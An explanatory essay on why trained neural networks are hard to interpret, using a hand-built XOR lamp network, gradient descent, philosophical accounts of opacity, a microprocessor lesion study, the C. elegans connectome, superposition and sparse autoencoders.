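# Why neural networks are hard to explain, how reading them compares with reading a genome, and whether a more capable mind could do it

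## What is inside a trained neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical procedure that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of multiplication and addition. Neural networks recognise faces, translate documents and produce the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. What a network does with its input depends on its weights, or parameters, a long list of numbers set by a process called training before the network is put to use. Developers cannot fully explain why large networks give the answers they do, and a field of research called interpretability has developed to address this problem.

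Neural networks are hard to explain even when their weights are public. In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, under an open licence. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes running it on two ordinary machines. *Qwen3.6-27B* (Willison, 2026) lists the previous version, which has the same number of weights, as a 55.6-gigabyte download, or about two bytes per weight. Anyone with such a file can look up any weight exactly, though reading them all at one per second would take about 850 years. They can also record every intermediate number the model computes while producing an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron. Yet having all these numbers does not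 explain the model's answers, and nobody can use them to predict its reply to a new question without running it.

Researchers disagree about how little is understood. In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that when a model sums up a financial report, nobody can say in any precise way why it picks one word and not another. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is now more hopeful, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he proposes as a working hypothesis that people can already understand most of the individual units inside modern models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relayed a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata's and Hilton's claims may be closer than they sound,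 since a person can name what one unit responds to without knowing how billions of weights combine such responses into an answer.

### A network of nine numbers

A very small network shows what all these numbers are. Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and shines when exactly one switch is up. With up written as 1 and down as 0, this is the rule logicians call "exclusive or", or XOR. Teachers often use it because no formula that only multiplies each input by a number and adds the results can reproduce it. *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025) gives the geometric reason: if the four combinations of switch positions are plotted as the corners of a square, the two "lamp on" corners are diagonally opposite, so no single straight line can separate them from the other two.

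Two neurons are enough to overcome this limitation. A neuron is a unit of a network that combines several input numbers into one output number. Each neuron here has its own two weights and a third number called the bias, which we also count as a weight. It multiplies each of the two switch values by the corresponding weight, adds the results and the bias, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The network then combines the two neurons' outputs.

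- Neuron A: 1 × switch 1 + 1 × switch 2 + 0, with negatives set to zero
- Neuron B: 1 × switch 1 + 1 × switch 2 − 1, with negatives set to zero
- Output: 1 × A − 2 × B + 0

Now put both switches up. Neuron A gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Neuron B gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, and the lamp stays dark, as it should. The full set of cases looks like this:

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
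|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The nine numbers in the formulas are the weights, which stay the same whatever the switches do. The numbers in the columns for A and B are activations, temporary results that the network computes for one input and then discards. Most interpretability research studies activations, so the distinction matters when reading it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that studying activations addresses what an AI is thinking, and studying weights addresses the harder question of why it is thinking that. They make this point in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

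The lamp network can be explained completely in one sentence. Neuron A counts the switches that are up, neuron B comes on only when both are up, and the output cancels the count in that case. A second network with different weights makes the lamp behave identically in all four cases. In this network, A computes switch 1 minus switch 2, B computes switch 2 minus switch 1, both set negative results to zero as before, and the output adds the two. Neither neuron counts switches; each detects that one particular switch is up alone. Someone who tested only the lamp couldn't tell which network controlled it. A single weight also means little by itself, since the weight of 1 from the first switch to neuron A is part of a count in one network and part of a comparison in the other.

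### How training sets the weights

A person chose the nine numbers above already knowing the answer, an approach that does not scale to large networks. *Breaking Through*, a university course chapter on networks with more than one layer, says that in 1969 people could already design a network for XOR by hand but had no broadly effective method for finding the weights automatically. It places this distinction at the centre of that period's scepticism about neural networks. Gradient descent eventually provided such a method, and nearly all large networks now depend on it.

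It goes as follows. Suppose the last weight in the first lamp network stood at −1.5 instead of −2. With both switches up, the output would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, when the right answer is 0. Square the gap to get a measure of error, which practitioners call the loss: 0.25. Now ask what a slight change in the weight would do. Raising it to −1.49 makes the output 0.51 and the loss 0.2601, so up is the wrong direction, and the loss climbs by about 1 for each unit of increase in the weight. That rate is the slope, or gradient. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against it:

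new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes to −1.6, the output to 0.4 and the loss to 0.16. The next step takes the weight to −1.68. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to −2, so after twenty steps the weight is about −1.99.

Real training adjusts all the weights at once, over a vast number of examples. indepth.dev's *How neural networks learn* describes the same cycle for networks of any size: make predictions, measure the loss, work out the slope for every weight, and update the weights. The backpropagation algorithm finds all the slopes together by working backwards from the output, so nobody has to nudge billions of weights one by one. The starting weights are random because researchers don't know how to choose good ones in advance. For the lamp, one random start might lead to the network that counts and another to the network that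 compares. From some starts, a network this small gets stuck and never solves the problem.

People write the procedure that sets the weights, but nobody decides what any weight should be at any point in this cycle. The procedure can be short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model. Karpathy says in *microgpt* that the program contains all the algorithmic content needed and that "everything else is just efficiency". The model has 4,192 parameters, as Julio notes in *Demystifying AI*; the largest commercial models have trillions. A competent programmer can understand all 200 lines without learning what any one of those trillions of parameters is for.

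In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the readable code is the machinery that grows the AI, not the AI itself. They think much public confusion comes from missing this distinction. An engineer who hears that nobody understands what goes on inside these systems may object, taking it as a criticism of the training process, which engineers understand fairly well.

### Deep Blue, and what "grown" leaves out

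Older AI programs did not have this gap between the code and what produces the program's behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They say its engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant, including the numbers it generated while running, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would affect its play.

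Hsu (1999), who worked on Deep Blue, explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the team tried to put as much chess knowledge as possible onto the chip and keep it adjustable, so that they could respond to weaknesses that appeared during a match. Deep Blue had "weights" too, but each belonged to a feature of a chess position that a person had picked out and named. Hsu also reports that chess computers sometimes behave in strange ways never seen in human play, because they optimise precisely what their programmers tell them to. So the builders could not foresee every move even though they knew what every number meant, but they did know where to look when a move was bad. The makers of a large neural network mostly don't know where to look when it makes a mistake.

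Yudkowsky and Soares describe neural networks as "grown, not crafted" in the title of the second chapter of their book, whose online companion is *Resources for Chapter 2*. Amodei credits a similar line, "grown more than they are built", to the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that a gardener can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how the plant works.

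This accurately describes where the weights come from, but it understates how much people decide. They choose the architecture (how many neurons there are and how they connect), the data, and the objective that defines the loss. Amodei acknowledges this in a footnote, comparing it to choosing the species of a plant and putting up a trellis. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise stress, in *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, that modern AI depends on insights that look simple afterwards but can take decades to reach. The comparison in the LessWrong essay *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* may be closer. A dog breeder writes no genes, but sheepdogs herd sheep because breeders selected for it. People's choices may even affect how readable the network is. Cammarata reports that ordinary changes to the architecture of an old image-recognition network, with the same size and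 training data, made nearly all the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where before they had been almost wholly baffling.

Since late 2026 there has also been an exception to the rule that only training sets the weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, with no training. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* reports that such direct writing had been limited to small networks or to sparse edits of existing ones. Kim went further, using an AI-written program to fill 97% of a language model's stored weights with statistics about text, but still trained the remaining 103-million-parameter network by gradient descent.

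### How a language model produces text

Most of the neural networks now debated are language models. A language model splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers of neurons and related operations, all governed by the weights, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary that indicates how likely it is to come next. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. The weights stay fixed during this process, while new activations are computed for each token. Developers don't program in rules of grammar or facts about the world. In the main phase of training, the model is trained only to predict the next token in existing text, over trillions of repetitions, and developers then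 train it further to make its answers useful.

A small success from 2024 illustrates what explaining such a model involves. Language models of the time often answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce had recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, and had trained a second AI to summarise the findings in English. When the model made this mistake, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. Among dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed those activations and the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky, who recounts the demonstration, applauded it and remarked that the same fault in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix. The finding concerns activations and doesn't explain how the weights cause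 a question about decimals to activate positions associated with Bible verses.

### The genome, and three questions

DNA is a molecule that carries information as a sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. An organism's genome is its complete set of DNA, which in humans is about three billion letters long. A gene is a stretch of that sequence that cells use to make a product. In most familiar cases the product is a protein, and proteins do much of the body's work, such as digesting food, carrying oxygen and contracting muscles. An organism's genotype is its inherited sequence. Its phenotype is the set of traits, such as height, blood group or a tendency to asthma, that develop from the genotype in a particular environment.

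Yudkowsky and Soares compare neural networks to genomes. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that scientists can link particular genes to particular traits, but would struggle to predict from one person's DNA how that person will behave across a wide range of conditions. In their view, engineers know even less about how a model's weights relate to its behaviour.

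The lamp network had nine weights, and one sentence explained it. Why can't people do the same for a network with billions of weights, when they can read every one? Is the genome a good guide to the difficulty, or are the two alike only in being very long strings of symbols? Is the obstacle in the networks or in the people reading them? Takehi and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, given only the 17,253 weights of a small network and no tools, named the video game the network had been trained to play. It is hard to imagine a person doing that by eye.

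## What it means for a system to be opaque

The meaning of "opaque" partly determines whether the obstacle lies in the networks or in the people reading them. Roughly, a system is opaque to someone who doesn't know its relevant workings. People can lack that knowledge for quite different reasons, and the term "black box" doesn't distinguish between them.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguishes three reasons a system can be opaque. One is secrecy. Many companies sell access to a language model without releasing its weights. Another is lack of skill, since most people can't read computer code even when it is public. The last is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. Training adjusts many quantities together, and they need not resemble any reason a person would give. In *Transparency in Complex Computational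 Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel applies Burrell's point to medicine. A doctor might justify a diagnosis of flu with three or four symptoms, while the diagnostic systems Creel describes weigh hundreds or thousands of small factors.

Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy, and a programming course teaches some of the skill. Neither removes the mismatch, so engineers who could carry out every multiplication in an open model such as Qwen 3.8 27B still can't explain its answers.

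### Opaque to whom, and when

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the most widely used definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), treating it as a relation between a process, a knower and a time. He was thinking of scientific simulations, whose steps are too many and too fast for anyone to check.

- A process is *opaque* to a knower at a given time if there is some relevant element of it that the knower does not know at that time.
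- A process is *essentially opaque* to a knower if the knower's nature makes it impossible ever to know all the relevant elements.

The lamp network was opaque to anyone who had seen only its nine weights, and stopped being opaque to them once they read the sentence explaining it, although the network itself had not changed. Whether a network is opaque depends partly on who is trying to understand it, just as a shelf can be out of a child's reach but within an adult's. Under this definition, a network could be opaque to every human and transparent to some other kind of mind.

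Whether a system is opaque depends on what counts as a relevant element. Humphreys leaves this open, remarking that it varies with the kind of process, and that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. For a neural network, the relevant elements seem to include more than the individual weights. If only the weights counted, Qwen 3.8 27B would be essentially opaque to humans just because life is too short to learn 27 billion numbers, and someone with a perfect memory and a thousand years would find it transparent. Yet that person could recite every weight and still have no idea why the model produces one word rather than another. If the relevant elements also include what the weights do in combination, a long life and a good memory aren't enough, and nobody yet knows whether a human mind could hold all those facts.

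Creel similarly objects to Humphreys's suggestion, in an earlier book, that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine every step. Creel argues that speed isn't the problem, because even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. And a person who worked through every step of a very long program might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result.

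Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, also finds Humphreys's definition too narrow, and proposes that opacity is a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. Adding understanding seems right for neural networks, where knowledge of the individual numbers is so easy to obtain. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and holds that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the knower's limits at all.

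### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Creel's own proposal is to stop treating transparency as a single thing. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, and programmers can write the same one in many ways and run it on many machines. Someone might therefore know any of the following about a program without knowing the others:

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out.
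- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code brings that algorithm about.
- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on one particular occasion, including what the hardware did and what data went in.

In the lamp example, functional knowledge is knowing that the network counts the switches that are up and cancels the count when both are. Structural knowledge is knowing that a bias of −1 keeps neuron B at zero until both switches are up. The table row where A gives 2 and B gives 1 is a record of a run.

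In real software, each of these can be missing. Climate models accumulate kludges, which are patches added to make the model work rather than for any reason in climate science. After enough of them, the program may no longer follow the algorithm in its documentation. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same quantities with two standard software packages and found coding errors unknown to their field, although scientists had been relying on both packages. When a balloon carries a telescope high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the telescope's memory, which nobody could discover by studying the algorithm or the code.

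Large neural networks can be transparent in one of these senses and opaque in another. Anyone with the weights can keep a perfect record of a run in which a network classifies an image. Creel argues that the observer still won't know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, and so lacks functional transparency. Creel adds in a footnote that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that the system has learned. Engineers mostly don't know the learned algorithm.

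### Predicting, controlling and explaining

People also say they understand a system when they can predict what it will do, control it, or explain it, but these are separate abilities.

Election forecasting shows that a model can be useful for prediction without explaining the outcome. In 1978 the economist Ray Fair published a model in which the party in power wins re-election when the economy is strong. Creel reports that later researchers found the correlation fairly robust but did not accept it as a satisfying theory, because nobody had explained the process behind it.

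Creel describes a case of control without explanation at Google. Engineers wanted to know what an image-recognition network had learned about dumbbells, so they started with random noise and kept altering it to raise the network's score for "dumbbell". The resulting pictures had forearms and biceps attached to the dumbbells, presumably because the training photographs did too. Creel says that researchers usually deal with such a fault by retraining the network, perhaps on dumbbells with no arms, because they can't easily tell which neurons to alter. Retraining may well cure the fault without anyone learning how the network recognises a dumbbell. Transluce's repair of the 9.11 mistake was more precise, but it too gave control over an answer without a full account of how the network's weights had produced it.

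A less familiar case is a system that people can explain but not predict. Deep Blue's builders knew their program thoroughly but could not foresee its moves, because they would have had to carry out its search themselves. Creel notes that for some computations, the only way to learn the output is to complete the calculation. Nobody can predict a language model's reply without running the model, but that does not by itself show that the model is beyond explanation.

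### The right level of description

A complete description can also fail to explain because it is at the wrong level. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a car's differential, the set of gears that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds while a single shaft drives both. The car needs one because the outer wheel travels further on a bend. In the ordinary design the speeds of the two wheels always average to the speed of the housing that holds the gears:

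housing speed = (left wheel speed + right wheel speed) ÷ 2

If a differential's housing turns 100 times on a long bend, the inner wheel might turn 95 times and the outer wheel 105. Yudkowsky and Soares think someone who asks how this works and gets a lecture on quantum fields is right to roll their eyes. The lecture may be true, and physics does in a sense determine everything the differential does, but the person asked about gears. Yudkowsky and Soares think facts about transistors, weights and gradient descent are similarly too low-level to help someone whose AI has just done something unexpected.

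The example assumes there is a level of gears to find. The differential has one because an engineer put it there, but nobody designed one into a neural network. A useful level can sometimes exist without a designer. Physicists can't track every atom in a gas, but they can predict and control the gas well using its temperature and pressure. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that brains have a similar level for complicated tasks. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry effects of experience going back to birth. Trained networks seem more like brains in this respect. Swapping the speeds of two identical gas atoms doesn't change the temperature, but the lamp no longer works if the lamp network's two output weights, 1 and −2, are swapped.

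Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend looking elsewhere. Their argument depends on whether a description can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Go has no known set of rules like this. People have long tried to distil it into instruction books, without much success, and the rules left out of any short list still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

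Recognising everyday objects may be even harder to compress, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Lillicrap and Kording use the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil. Children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. These facts do not follow from any general principle. In 2019 researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a person still could not read the shrunken versions.

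The code for making such a network is short by comparison, at fewer than 100 lines. Someone who knows this code can vary it and apply it to new problems, but with only the weights they could do little more than run the network on the task it already does. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people best understand networks through how they learn. They suggest that neuroscientists study brains the same way, since the rules for building a brain have to fit in a genome.

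This argument rests on what people had managed by 2019. It doesn't prove that no better description exists, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find one. They say its users could write a powerful network directly, without training. The hand-built lamp network is a tiny example of a network written this way. The reasoning about compression also has a gap. An encyclopedia doesn't compress to a page, but a reader can understand how its entries are arranged and look up the one on balloons. A network that stores a vast number of facts might likewise allow short explanations of particular answers, if each answer depends on only a few of them.

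### Whether the recipe explains a decision

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and a rejected applicant asks why. The bank replies that gradient descent adjusted the weights to reduce errors on past loans. This is true, but it applies equally to everyone the bank accepted, so it doesn't explain what made the difference in this case. The learning rule doesn't even determine which procedure the network uses, since the same training recipe can produce either the lamp network that counts or the one that compares. Lillicrap and Kording concede that, beyond pointing to the weights and basic operations, they cannot say how a network decides between a cat and a dog.

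The difference matters in practice. Creel cites the European Union's data protection regulation, in effect since May 2018, as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that affect them. Telling them the learning rule would hardly satisfy that right.

The history of training does explain some things that the finished network doesn't reveal, such as the arms on the dumbbells. Creel's more serious example is the risk scores that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these scores rely on the number of previous arrests. Where police arrest people of one race more often than another for the same conduct, the scores carry that bias into sentencing, and a defendant could study the algorithm and the code without discovering it. Finding it requires knowing how the data was collected. But the data's history explains only a tendency across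 many cases, not how the program arrived at any one defendant's score.

### A chip with every transistor mapped

These distinctions suggest an experiment in which researchers get a complete record of the parts and activity of a system that people already understand, then see whether standard methods recover the known explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's video game console.

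A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several copies of the chip in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches, connect. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated like three behaviours of an animal. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, a far more complete record than any neuroscientist has of a brain. It produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

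Jonas and Kording then applied the methods that neuroscientists use. One is to damage a part of the brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 186 were necessary for one game only. The transistors perform simple jobs such as helping to add two digits, and a given game happens to need some of those jobs while it starts. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, but a similar result in a brain study might lead someone to announce the discovery of Donkey Kong cells.

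Other methods also gave misleading results. A few transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, which in a neuron would look like sensitivity to light, but none of them had any direct connection with brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but it missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall. Analyzing all the transistors together did identify the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory, but this did not reveal how the chip computes.

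Jonas and Kording could say what was missing because textbooks explain how the processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with the help of arithmetic circuits, stores the result and repeats. Those circuits consist of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. An electrical engineering student who knows this has far less data than Jonas and Kording collected but a much better explanation of the chip. In Humphreys's terms, the same chip at the same moment is transparent to the student and opaque to someone limited to Jonas and Kording's methods. The student understands more largely because they have concepts, such as that of an adder, and so know what to look for.

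The study tested only certain methods under certain conditions. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of each game. They think the damage experiments would have been far more informative with special programs that made the chip perform one operation at a time, but they did not write any. They blame current approaches and do not claim that neuroscientists could never understand a processor. People who study neural networks can avoid some of these limitations because they can choose any input. But they face another difficulty, because a trained network may lack the tidy hierarchy that the chip had.

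Complete maps are still useful despite this result. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review of research on the wiring of whole brains, argues that nobody could make meaningful progress in reverse-engineering a microprocessor without a wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording agree that the map was the first crucial step, because there would have been no simulation without it.

### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long whose nervous system has 302 neurons. Biologists traced the connections between them in electron microscope images and published the wiring diagram in 1986. The complete diagram was not enough to explain how even this small nervous system works.

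Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, reports that biologists still largely don't know what 26 of the 46 classes of interneuron in the worm *C. elegans* do. Interneurons are the cells between those that sense the world and those that drive the muscles. It is easier to identify what sensory and motor neurons do, because a sensory neuron often has a visible ending in a sense organ and a motor neuron connects to a muscle. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) likewise reports that relatively little is known about how the interneurons jointly determine what the worm will do.

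The worm is an imperfect example, because its famous wiring diagram was never a full description. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) points to a major gap in the original wiring data for the nerve cord along the worm's underside. Even a perfect diagram would omit some signals. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one after another while imaging the responses of others, and measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs. The results differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because some signals pass between neurons outside the synapses, the junctions that the diagram records. A neural network's weights have no such gap, since together with the architecture and the input they determine everything the network computes. Henry (2026),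 in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, uses the worm to argue that a system is not a black box just because nobody fully understands it. The distinction is sound, but the chip illustrates it better because the data on the chip were complete.

Researchers have also learned from the worm's wiring. Emmons used newer maps to sort the neurons and muscles into ten groups by their connections, and suggests that three of the groups control different ways of searching: moving the nose towards things right in front of it, the head towards things nearby, and the whole body towards things further off. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) says the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour is unresolved, but lists features of the wiring that predict activity, especially in the circuits for movement.

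Emmons describes a difficulty that would remain even if the map were complete. Almost all of the worm's neurons do more than one job. The same cell may sense something, pass signals between other neurons and act directly on a muscle. The interneurons also connect to one another so heavily that biologists have struggled to say what any one of them is for.

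## Why the numbers cannot be read one at a time

Neurons in artificial networks often seem to have several functions too. In a famous case, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responded both to animals' faces and to the fronts of cars. The animals are foxes in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), but cats according to Cammarata, who studied the network at OpenAI. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

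When that neuron is active, an observer can't tell from it alone whether the picture contains a cat or a car. The network's later layers also need input from other neurons to distinguish the two, so the observer has to look at other neurons too.

Most neurons in early language models seemed to be at least this confusing. Cammarata recalls two measurements from 2023. Anthropic had a person grade neurons from a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the grader couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI had an AI explain the neurons instead, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

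The neuron may detect something that cats' faces and car fronts have in common but people overlook. Or the network may have more things to represent than it has neurons, so unrelated things have to share neurons. Researchers call this sharing superposition, and for several years many of them thought it was the main reason neurons were so hard to read.

### Five features in two numbers

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained very small networks on inputs whose features they had chosen. A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". In one experiment, the input consisted of five features, each a number that was often zero. The network had to compress them into two numbers, then rebuild all five.

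The trained network stored two features exactly and did not store the other three when the features were active most of the time, but it stored all five when they were rarely active.

The two stored numbers can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper. Each feature has its own arrow from the centre, and an active feature moves the point along its arrow. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the point has moved in the direction of that feature's arrow. If the arrows have length 1 and only one feature is active, at strength 1, the reading for any feature is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the active feature's arrow. Five evenly spaced arrows are 72 degrees apart, and their tips form a pentagon.

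| Angle from the active feature | Reading |
|---|---|
| 0° (the active feature itself) | 1.00 |
| 72° (its two nearest neighbours) | 0.31 |
| 144° (the other two) | −0.81 |

Only the active feature should give a reading. The network first subtracts 0.31 from every reading, using a negative bias like the one on neuron B in the lamp network, and this removes the leak into the neighbours. It then sets negative results to zero, which removes the readings that started at −0.81. The active feature now reads 0.69 instead of 1, but the network can correct that by making all the arrows about 1.2 times as long and adjusting the bias to match. It then recovers all five numbers perfectly from two, as long as only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues found that a version without the threshold, which could only multiply and add, stored just the two most important features.

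The scheme fails when the wrong features are active together. Suppose the features at 0° and 144° are both on, with arrows of length 1. The reading for each is then 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The feature between them is off, but both arrows add to its reading.

| Feature | Really on? | Reading | After subtracting 0.31 and removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | yes | 0.19 | 0 |
| 72° | no | 0.62 | 0.31 |
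| 144° | yes | 0.19 | 0 |
| 216° | no | −0.50 | 0 |
| 288° | no | −0.50 | 0 |

The network misses both active features and detects one that is absent. No method of reading could fix this, because the two arrows add up to exactly the point that the 72° feature would produce by itself at a strength of 0.62. Two neighbouring features cause less error when they are active together. Each reads 1.31, which is too high, but no other feature shows up.

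So superposition lets a network store more features but causes errors when features coincide. A rough calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose each feature is either fully on or fully off, independently of the others, and let p be the chance that a feature is on. Storing two features exactly and guessing the average for the other three gives a mean squared error of 3p(1 − p). At p = 5% this is 0.14, while the pentagon with lengthened arrows gives about 0.03. At p = 50% it is 0.75, while the pentagon gives about 1.5. The errors are equal when each feature is on roughly a quarter of the time.

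Many features of language are far rarer than that. Most sentences aren't in French, don't mention baseball and contain no DNA sequences, and very few combine all three features. Large models also have many more dimensions than a sheet of paper. With a list of 4,096 numbers, two random directions are nearly at right angles, and the typical leak between them is about 0.016 instead of 0.31.

A network that stores features like this is hard to read one number at a time. On the sheet of paper, the horizontal coordinate is 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for two others and −0.81 for the last two. Someone who recorded only that coordinate would see it respond to all five features and might conclude that it was too polysemantic to interpret. They would need to know the direction of each arrow, which the network does not label. The experiment shows that training can find this arrangement when it helps,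 but not how much large language models rely on it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers might be able to recover them from activations. The most popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a long list of features, often called a dictionary. Researchers run the original model on a large amount of text, record its activations at some layer, and train the autoencoder on the recordings. If x is one list of recorded activations, the autoencoder works as follows:

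- strengths = W₁ × x + b₁, with negatives set to zero
- rebuilt x = W₂ × strengths + b₂
- loss = (distance between x and rebuilt x)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The list of strengths has one entry for each feature in the dictionary and is usually much longer than x. Each column of W₂ gives one feature's direction, and researchers keep the column's length fixed. The first part of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises using many features, or using them strongly. The researcher chooses the number λ, which sets the balance between the two penalties.

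The pentagon shows why the second part helps. If only the 72° feature is on, at strength 1, the autoencoder can rebuild that point using the 72° arrow alone, for a total strength of 1. It could also use the arrows at 0° and 144°, but each would need a strength of 1.62, for a total of 3.24. A dictionary made of the sheet's horizontal and vertical directions would need a total of 1.26. Over many examples, the dictionary with the lowest total strength is the one whose directions match the real features, provided those features are rarely on together. When the 0° and 144° features are on together, the autoencoder gives the 72° feature a strength of 0.62, just as the network did.

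In the 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The next year Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified this feature enough, the model described itself as the bridge. This was evidence that the feature affected the model's behaviour and was more than a pattern in the recorded activity.

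Features that make sense to a researcher may not be the ones the model uses. If the dictionary were a list of the model's real parts, training the autoencoder again from a different random start should give roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose tried this on Llama 3 8B in 2025, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, and only around 30% of the features matched. Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its contents, since a larger one may split a feature for a broad subject into many narrow ones. There may be no single correct level of detail, and if so, a researcher can't treat any one dictionary as the list of the model's parts.

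The labels can also mislead. Researchers usually name a feature after the passages that activate it most strongly, but the name often fits its weaker activations less well, and those are far more common. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome fault, which they called absorption. A feature that seemed to mark words beginning with S stayed inactive on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" also encoded its first letter. This happens because the training loss is lower when one feature is active instead of two. Someone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the first letter of "short".

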